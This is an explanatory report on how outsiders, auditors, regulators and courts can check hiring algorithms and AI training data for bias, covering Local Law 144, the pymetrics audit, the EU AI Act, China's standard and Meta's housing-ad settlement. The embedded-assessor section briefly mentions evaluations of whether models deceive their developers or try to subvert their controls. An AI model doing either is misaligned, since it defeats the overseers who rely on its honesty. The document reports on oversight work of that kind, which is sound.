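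To count as independent, an auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the software. The auditor also may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still pay for the audit, so it can choose its auditor and switch the next year if it dislikes the result.

The audit measures outcomes rather than training data mainly because of whom the city can regulate. The law applies to employers, and most of them lease their software from vendors that may be based elsewhere. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio with only a record of how the software treated each applicant.

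Measuring outcomes captures the effect of proxies such as career breaks, even if no one thought to look for them. But the ratio does not show the cause of a gap, so the employer may not know what to fix. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it does not require the employer to fix the gap, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Few employers posted an audit

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%).

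These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Each employer judges for itself whether it meets this definition, so two employers can use the same model and only one will need an audit. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might consider its software exempt, or might have hidden the audit because the result was bad. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether the employer is obeying the law.

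Nearly all of the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that New York's hiring software is fair, because employers with good results have the most reason to publish. The fine for breaking the publication rule is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 might therefore save money by not publishing its audit.

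The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, did little to change this calculation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that the agency handled complaints inconsistently, seldom looked for violations on its own and did not review bias audits adequately. The city accepted most of the audit's recommendations.

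Enforcement may become stricter. The agency has more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More inspectors could find missing audits, but that would not make median scores or pooled ratios more informative.

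### The audit of pymetrics

A hired auditor can see much more than Local Law 144 requires. The best-documented example is an audit of pymetrics, which screened job applicants with short computer games. For each client, pymetrics asked some of the client's successful employees to play the games, then trained a model to distinguish them from other players. Applicants who played like those employees scored well. If a client had mostly promoted men, the training data could carry that bias.

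pymetrics said that it dealt with this by testing each model before use on people whose sex and ethnicity it knew. It would retrain any model that failed the four-fifths rule. Four researchers from Northeastern University checked this claim, and reported the results in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. They had access to the company's source code, documentation and data, and asked five questions:

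- Does the code carry out the four-fifths test correctly?
- Do the models use sex or ethnicity as an input?
- Could someone get a biased model past the test?
- Are there safeguards against mistakes and tampering by staff?
- Are the company's assumptions about its data sound?

Pymetrics passed the audit. Its code worked as the company had claimed, and its models did not use sex or ethnicity as inputs. No outsider could have established this from the models' outputs. But the researchers did not examine whether the games identified people who would do the job well, so a model could pass the audit even if it chose applicants for the wrong reasons.

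Critics objected to the financial relationship, in which pymetrics paid Northeastern about $104,000 for the audit. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), the academic paper, had eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft argued in 2022 that research on AI fairness should learn from medicine, where studies have shown how companies' funding can distort evaluations of their own products.

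Wilson and colleagues could reply that a company will not open its source code to outsiders without a contract, and that their contract let them publish whatever they found. The money went to the university, and only the four Northeastern researchers signed the report on the results. They also published materials from the audit on a page called *Algorithm Audits* so that others could judge their work.

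The audit is good evidence that pymetrics' code did what the company said, but much weaker evidence about hiring software in general, because a company that expected to fail would probably not have invited auditors.

A company can also exaggerate what an audit covered. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells video interviews, announced that an outside audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness. Alex Engler, who studied early audits of this kind for Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, read the report and objected that it covered only one use and left out the facial analysis that critics had attacked.

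### Letting the auditor draw the sample

A company can mislead an auditor who receives only the data it picks. Suppose the résumé company leaves 1,000 rejected women out of the auditor's file. The women's selection rate becomes 800 out of 3,000, or 26.7%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.89. The remaining records are all genuine, so the auditor will find no errors in them.

The remedy is for the auditor to choose the records:

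1. The company gives the auditor a numbered list of all its applications, showing only each applicant's sex. It cannot change the list afterwards.
2. The auditor checks the list against a source that the company does not control, such as a job site's own record of who applied. If 1,000 of the 10,000 applications are missing, a random 50 from the job site would all appear on the list only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, of the time.
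3. The auditor picks 400 men and 400 women at random.
4. The company hands over the full records of those 800 people. The auditor reports any that it fails to produce.

With 800 records, the auditor would typically measure the true ten-point gap to within about three percentage points. That is enough to show the gap is real, and the company has to open only 8% of its files. The second step matters most, because a random sample from an incomplete list is just as misleading as the list.

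Local Law 144 requires nothing like this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. An employer may leave out certain periods of past data if it discloses this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the auditing firm Eticas, built software to automate these audits. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, lists the reliability of the data among the main problems.

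For web text, the auditor would need to sample the data both before and after filtering to detect biased filters like C4's word list.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution each year, but each plant hired and paid its own. An auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

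Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Of 473 plants, they randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
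- Independent engineers returned to some of the plants, also chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

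The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. In 2015 Gujarat's pollution regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state.

A hiring-software vendor that picks its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest, and the remedy could be similar. A city could collect a fee from every employer that uses such software, assign auditors from a list and pay a second auditor to repeat some of the work. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment would help without the central fund or the repeat measurements.

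Auditing bias also differs from auditing pollution in important ways. A chimney has a true level of emissions, which a second engineer can measure. Two honest auditors of the résumé model could report different results because one compared selection rates and the other compared error rates, so repeat audits would work only if someone fixed the measure, the groups and the data in advance. Random assignment also requires many competent auditors, and there are enough for impact ratios but probably not for the largest language models. Gujarat's regulator could punish or close a plant that exceeded the limits, whereas New York sets no limit for employers.

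### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two leading developers began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. The assessors work on safety, such as whether models deceive their developers. The same arrangement could work for bias in training data, though that is only an inference. The terms are still a useful guide to what such companies will accept.

Anthropic announced in October that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Instead, outsiders can see this information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

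Anthropic has given six METR employees desks, company equipment and about the same access as its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories it defined in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

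Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but must trust METR about what it showed. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), he asked for a confidential copy instead. He accepted that there was a case for keeping secrets from the public, but not from a parliamentary committee.

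OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ for each.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
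| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that uses rewards | Covers one training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |

Transluce's terms are the most fully documented. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff and can request the removal of confidential information from the report, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

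Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise says that Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work is essential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

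Critics said this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had narrow assignments and could not read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

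In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says assessors can receive training data when their work needs it. An assessor of bias would need that data, the instructions given to data labelers, and a chance to talk to the engineers who built the filters. The redactions should be easier to agree on than in METR's case, because bias statistics are usually of little use to a competitor. But OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their assessors and could end the arrangement, the problem that Gujarat's reform removed. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

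### Accreditation and levels of assurance

Anyone can currently offer to audit an AI system for bias, and two systems described as "audited" may have received very different amounts of scrutiny. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes borrowing methods from financial auditing. The auditor would check a company's claims against written criteria fixed in advance, and the paper derives such criteria for Local Law 144.

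Accountants already distinguish between two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor mainly asks questions and checks whether the figures are plausible, then reports that nothing suggested they were wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests the records and states an opinion that the figures are right. If the résumé company reported an impact ratio of 0.89, an auditor giving limited assurance might accept its file of 9,000 applications after checking the arithmetic. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would compare the file with the job site's records and discover that women were missing from it.

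In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI developers. The lowest is a time-limited assessment, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They wrote the scale for safety and security, but a similar scale for bias audits would let readers see how thoroughly the auditor had checked.

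Accreditation would address a different problem, that an auditor may be incompetent or dishonest. An accrediting body would set requirements for auditors and withdraw accreditation from those that failed to meet them. The standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets such requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, but those certificates do not cover the fairness of the data. Raji and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a public board oversee AI auditors.

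The history of accounting suggests that licensing auditors is not enough. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, was licensed when it approved the misleading accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a board, funded largely by a fee on listed companies, to inspect those companies' auditors. Each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, but a committee of independent directors now makes the choice instead of the managers whose figures the auditor checks.

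## What can regulators and courts see that others cannot?

A company can refuse an outside auditor or let the contract lapse, but it cannot lawfully refuse a regulator or judge with the power to demand its records. The EU has the clearest legal right to inspect training data, although most of that right has yet to take practical effect. China expects developers to sample their own data. In the United States, lawsuits have done the most to open training data to outsiders.

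### The EU's right to see the datasets

The strongest powers in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems such as hiring software. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers' data practices must cover where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what the provider assumes they measure.

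The last requirement would matter most for the résumé model, because the company would have to state its assumption that "hired by a manager" means "suitable". The makers of the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have had to state that they were using cost to measure illness. But Article 10 sets no minimum impact ratio. The data must be "sufficiently representative", and the company is the first to judge what is sufficient.

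Article 74 lets officials check that judgement. Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers must give these authorities "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and test datasets, as far as they need them for their work. Officials can use remote access, so they do not always have to take a copy. An authority can get source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and has already found that tests and documents were not enough.

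An official could therefore count the 800 hires among 4,000 women, ask for the same figures by office, and find that the whole gap came from the South office, which no public summary or name test could show.

National equality bodies, which enforce discrimination law, have less direct access. The version of the amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026) lets them ask the market surveillance authority for any information or documents they need, and the authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. The provision does not mention datasets. The officials who know most about discrimination may therefore have to rely on officials who know more about product safety to examine the data.

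### Which powers apply now

| Rule | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Examining high-risk data for bias | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Article 74 | Authorities' access to high-risk datasets | Since 2 August 2026, but with little to enforce until the Article 10 dates |
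| Article 91 | Documents and information about general-purpose models | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 92 | Evaluations of general-purpose models | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 78 | Confidentiality | Now |

The EU planned to apply the high-risk rules in August 2026 but postponed them because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their authorities.

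An exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system on the market when the rules take effect must comply only if its design later changes significantly. If the résumé company starts selling its software in November 2027 and does not change the design, it may never have to examine its data under Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Ordinary discrimination law covers both old and new systems but does not give officials the same access to the data.

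### General-purpose models

The act's rules for general-purpose models contain no explicit right to see the training data. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may demand the documents a provider must keep and any other information needed to assess its compliance. Those documents must describe the origin of the data, how the developer filtered them and, where applicable, its methods for detecting bias. The documents contain much more than the public summary, but they are still the company's own description of its data.

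If that information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Article 92* page mentions access through programming interfaces, other technical means and source code, but not training data. The Commission could argue that "any additional information" in Article 91 includes a sample of the data. A company could reply that legislators named datasets in the rules for high-risk systems and would have named them here too if they had wanted to include them.

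The position changes if the developer of a general-purpose model builds a high-risk product on it. Suppose OpenAI sold hiring software based on GPT-6. The AI Office would supervise that software and would have the same right to access its datasets as a national authority has. Article 74 covers datasets "used for the development" of the system, which could mean the trillions of tokens behind GPT-6 or only the data that OpenAI used to adapt it for hiring. If a start-up built the software on GPT-6 instead, a national authority would supervise the start-up, which probably could not hand over OpenAI's data.

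For the products it supervises, the AI Office can start with a "simple request", which the company does not have to answer, but a misleading answer risks a fine. The AI Office can also issue a binding decision and impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover until it complies. For a company with annual sales of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day. Officials can enter the company's offices in the EU, copy data, question staff and order the company to preserve records.

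### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies. Its spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

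Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the fullest account, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge. The Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a summary of their training data, how they comply with copyright law. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

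None of these accounts mentions a question about bias. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, says the Commission will not audit the content of training data, though it can act on complaints or on alerts from its panel of independent experts. The AI Office has the power to ask how a developer checked its data for bias, but there is no public sign yet that it has.

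Formal requests may also remain rare. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers if those fail.

### China's sampling rule

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It tells developers how to check their training data in figures, which Article 10 does not. Before using a source, the developer samples it and rejects it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The developer then checks the whole collection in two ways:

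- People read at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must pass.
- Software, such as keyword lists and classifiers, checks a random sample of at least 10% of the collection, and at least 98% must pass.

An item fails if it contains any of 31 kinds of risk, which the standard sorts into five categories.

| Category | Kinds of risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the country's image, promoting terrorism |
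| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy, damaging someone's reputation |
| Failure to meet the needs of particular services | 2 | Inaccurate content in a medical service |

Even a sample of 4,000 with no faulty items shows only that fewer than about one item in 1,333 is faulty, by the rule of three. The standard allows far more, since a sample with 160 faulty items still passes.

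The pass rate counts discriminatory and political content together, so it reveals little about either. The 160 failures could all be racial insults or all be criticism of the government. The rule is also applied to one item at a time, so it misses bias that appears only in comparisons between groups. All 10,000 records in the résumé data would pass. Trying to meet the standard could also make a developer's data less representative, because the easiest way to remove discriminatory text is to delete everything that contains certain words, as C4's filter did.

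The standard is formally voluntary, but developers must register with the Chinese authorities any public service that can influence opinion, and the authorities expect an assessment that follows the standard. Developers can do this assessment themselves, so unless the authorities decide to check it, they have only a number that the company produced from a sample it drew itself.

### Meta's housing advertisements

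A US case shows how a government can supervise an algorithm's results without publishing any data. In 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook of letting advertisers exclude groups from seeing housing advertisements and of using software that steered the advertisements towards some groups. That year, researchers led by Muhammad Ali and Piotr Sapiezynski found that Facebook's software skewed who saw an advertisement even when the advertiser had not asked it to. Advertisements for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% women. The software had learned from users' past behaviour who was likely to respond.

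The Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and settled on the same day in June 2022. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing. More importantly, it agreed to build a system that would reduce differences between the people who could have seen a housing advertisement and those who did. Meta's Variance Reduction System, introduced in January 2023, has four steps:

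1. The advertiser chooses an audience, and Meta starts showing the advertisement.
2. After enough people have seen it, the system compares them, as a group, with the whole eligible audience by sex and estimated ethnicity.
3. If the two differ, the system changes how strongly the advertisement competes for the next places on users' screens.
4. It measures again and repeats the adjustment for as long as the advertisement runs.

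Suppose women make up half of the eligible audience for an apartment advertisement but account for 620 of the first 1,000 views, a gap of 12 percentage points. If the system splits the next 1,000 views evenly, women will account for 1,120 of 2,000, or 56%, and the gap will fall to six points.

Meta took users' sex from their profiles but did not ask about ethnicity. It estimated ethnicity from surnames and postcodes, and added noise to the group totals to protect privacy. The system that adjusted the advertisements received only these totals. The estimates are a weakness because wrong guesses can hide a gap between groups.

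Meta and the Justice Department agreed that by the end of 2023 the gap would be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated ethnicity. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which both sides had accepted as the outside reviewer, checked Meta's figures every four months. Meta had to give the firm whatever information it needed, and a court could enforce the agreement until June 2026. According to the reports the Justice Department published, Meta was meeting its targets.

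Anyone could therefore read the targets and the results, while the advertising data and the users' estimated ethnicity stayed inside Meta. The arrangement also avoided some problems of a privately hired auditor, because the government had to agree to the measure, the pass mark and the reviewer, and Meta could not end the reviews when it disliked a result.

But a company can meet a target without achieving the target's purpose. In 2025, Basileal Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system from outside by buying real advertisements. They found that it reduced the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also pointed out that the settlement counts views rather than people, and that Meta could close a gap by showing an advertisement less often to the favoured group without showing it more often to anyone else. The agreement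 allowed this, so Guidehouse could not have reported it as a breach.

The settlement also required Meta to correct the skew, but not to find out which patterns in its data had produced it. Correcting the result was quicker than tracing the source, but it does not correct any skew in other products that learn from the same data.

### Inspection rooms in copyright cases

US courts can reach training data through discovery, the stage before a trial when each side must give the other relevant evidence. Copyright owners have used it most. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors who were suing it agreed on how the authors' lawyers and experts could inspect its training data:

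- OpenAI provided the data on a computer without internet access, in a secure room.
- Visitors signed a confidentiality agreement and could not bring in phones, cameras or their own computers.
- They could take notes but could not copy the training data into them.

These rules protect the data well but make the search slow. In its own lawsuit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* searched the data on two virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI, the defendant, had set up and controlled. The newspaper's lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when, on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased search results and programs from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names, so the results no longer showed where the newspaper's articles had appeared in the data. The newspaper's lawyers said they had no reason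 to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspaper had requested.

Discovery also depends on the company to identify what is relevant. Law360 reports that in September 2026 a judge doubted Meta's list of nine magazine issues after the copyright owners pointed out how short it was. But unlike a reader who doubts a public summary, a judge can order a company to search again, question its staff under oath and punish it for withholding evidence.

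### Why discovery serves litigants rather than the public

A claimant first needs enough evidence to file a lawsuit and survive an early motion to dismiss. Someone who never learns that an algorithm rejected her will not get that far. Claimants who do may ask only for evidence relevant to their case. The authors' experts were looking for books and had no reason to count how often the data linked women with nursing. Confidentiality orders usually prevent experts from sharing what they saw, and most cases settle before trial.

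Some evidence becomes public when lawyers quote it in court. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Meta's request to black out parts of its internal messages about pirated books, writing that the request was "designed to avoid negative publicity" rather than to protect business secrets. A June 2025 ruling in a case against Anthropic revealed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. No developer's public summary has revealed anything comparable.

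Discovery can expose people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the users had no say in whether their conversations were shared.

Discovery in a discrimination case would be more useful for finding bias. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a judge let him seek out other applicants over 40 to join his age-discrimination claim, and Workday later had to say which employers had used certain AI features. Workday denies that its software discriminates. Discovery in a case like this could give experts the applications, scores and outcomes together, which they need to calculate an impact ratio and look for its cause.

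European courts offer much less discovery, but a claimant may not need it. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. In 2012 the EU's highest court ruled that Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview, had no right to see the successful applicant's file. But it also ruled that a court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as part of the evidence against it. This gives companies a reason to open their records even when nobody can force them to.

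### Do regulators have the staff and the time?

A regulator with few experts may not know what to ask for. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office supervises some of the largest companies in the world, whose models change every few months. National authorities depend on what their governments are willing to spend.

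However, a small team can find bias in many systems. With the data, one statistician could calculate the résumé model's impact ratio in an afternoon. The AI Office can hire outside experts and make a company that has broken the rules pay for the investigation. Web-scale data are harder to check, but officials could still require the developer to run a specified count, and could then repeat part of it themselves.

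Even with access, regulators must still decide what to count. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office still depends on definitions that developers choose, including what counts as "safe" and when a test is conclusive. She proposes that the Office publish its own list of where developers make these judgements, so that every company has to explain them. The same idea would work for bias, where the result can depend on the choice of measure. An open letter summarised by Uuk also complains that the most demanding rules rest on companies' own declarations, and says the EU needs the capacity to verify them.

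Public enforcement is also slow. Four years and nine months passed between the accusation against Facebook and the deadline for Meta's final targets. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but the duty to examine hiring data begins more than three years later. The prospect of fines can make companies act faster. Many had published their EU training-data summaries by the time enforcement began, although the AI Accountability Lab believed 20 models still lacked one.

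### Secrets in government hands

Companies reasonably fear that officials will leak their data or lose it to hackers. In 2015 the US government's personnel office discovered that hackers had stolen records from background checks on 21.5 million people.

The AI Act has safeguards against the risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, authorities must protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data, keep the data secure and delete them once no longer needed. Remote access is safer still, because an official who runs a count on the company's computers never holds a copy. But the company then controls the machine, as OpenAI did in the *New York Times* case, and could show the official an altered dataset.

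*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the law gives sensitive information to small audiences under a duty of secrecy, while the public gets a summary. People who distrust the company must therefore trust the regulator. If the regulator examines the résumé data and takes no action, outsiders cannot tell whether it found no bias, found some and accepted the company's explanation, or never calculated the ratio.

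A regulator can reduce this problem by publishing results without the data, as the Justice Department did with Guidehouse's reports. When the AI Office finds that a system breaks the rules, or when it accepts a company's promise to change the system, it must publish the company's name and the main content of its decision. The Office prefers to begin with informal dialogues, and it does not have to publish what it learns in them.

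### Governments disagree about what bias is

A government that can inspect training data can also pressure companies to change it, and governments want different things. China's standard, for example, treats insults to ethnic groups and threats to the political system as the same kind of fault.

President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, and its examples include altering how models represent race or sex and building in concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". In December 2025, the White House budget office gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as model cards, but under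 the order they should avoid demanding sensitive technical details where they can. The order therefore gives the government influence over models but little new insight into their data.

Under EU equality law, a rule that looks neutral can be illegal if it puts one sex or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer shows that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. An employer would therefore have to justify using a résumé model with an impact ratio of 0.67. The US Justice Department, by contrast, now argues that unequal results alone cannot make an employer liable under federal job-discrimination law, so it might not bring a case like the one against Meta today.

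A developer that sells the same language model in the US and the EU could face opposite complaints. If it adjusts the model to show more women as engineers, a US agency might object that it has distorted the output. If it leaves the model alone and a European employer uses it to rank engineers, rejected women might have a claim for indirect discrimination. Both US and EU law, however, prohibit treating an applicant worse because of their sex. EU law also limits how far an employer can favor women. In 1995 the EU's highest court struck down a rule in Bremen that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented.

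A company's definition of bias is as open to dispute as a government's, and outsiders often cannot see it, whereas people can challenge a public rule in court or vote out the politicians who made it. Regulators can also separate facts from judgement by requiring counts before deciding what the counts mean. Officials in Washington and Brussels might disagree about whether the résumé company had discriminated, but both would need to know that it hired 1,800 of 6,000 men and 800 of 4,000 women.

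## Can a fact about the data be checked without anyone outside seeing it?

A regulator with access to the résumé data can confirm that the company hired 800 of 4,000 women, but everyone else must trust the regulator. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could let outsiders check such a figure while the records stay hidden. With an enclave, an auditor sends a program to the data and gets back only the results. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company calculates the figure and publishes a mathematical proof that it did so correctly.

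### Analysing records without seeing them

A team at the University of Oxford built OpenSAFELY, one of the largest secure enclaves, during the COVID-19 pandemic. It covers the family doctors' records of more than 99% of people in England (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024, *OpenSAFELY*). Earlier plans to copy such records into a central database had led three million people to opt out, says the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind the platform.

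In most enclaves, approved researchers can look at individual records through a remote desktop. OpenSAFELY does not allow this. An analysis has five steps:

1. OpenSAFELY generates dummy data, which are random records with the same structure as the real ones.
2. The researcher writes a program and tests it on the dummy data.
3. OpenSAFELY runs the program on the real records, in the data centres that already hold them, and lists the run in a public log.
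4. The researcher looks at the resulting tables and graphs inside the enclave.
5. Two trained people check that the results could not identify anyone before they let them out.

OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* requires researchers to delete any figure that describes seven or fewer patients and round the other counts to the nearest five. Rounding makes it harder to single out a person by comparing totals. If one table shows 18 people with a disease and another shows that 17 of them are men, the published figures are 20 and 15. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* (2025) also bans results that could identify a doctor, a practice or a local authority.

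According to OpenSAFELY, researchers must publish their programs with their results, or within 12 months of running them if they never finish the project. Anyone can therefore see what each researcher did with the records. Outsiders must still place some trust in insiders, because a few staff can access the records directly for maintenance. OpenSAFELY's *Type One Opt Outs* explains that these staff never use their access for research, but that the public log does not show this access.

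Until 2026, researchers could use OpenSAFELY only for questions about COVID-19. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) announced that the service would accept other studies, at £25,000 per project. By January, more than 80% of practices had agreed to take part in the wider service, according to minutes from OpenSAFELY (2026). But that month, researchers could not access the records stored by one of the two companies that hold them, while that company and the health service negotiated over funding.

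### Would an enclave work for training data?

An auditor of the résumé company could write a program that counts applicants and hires by sex and office, test it on invented applications, and send it in. The main figures would pass OpenSAFELY's rules unchanged, since 6,000, 1,800, 4,000 and 800 are all multiples of five. But the rules would hide very small counts, such as six hires from one ethnic group.

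The same method could work for web text, if the developer kept the versions from before and after filtering in the enclave.

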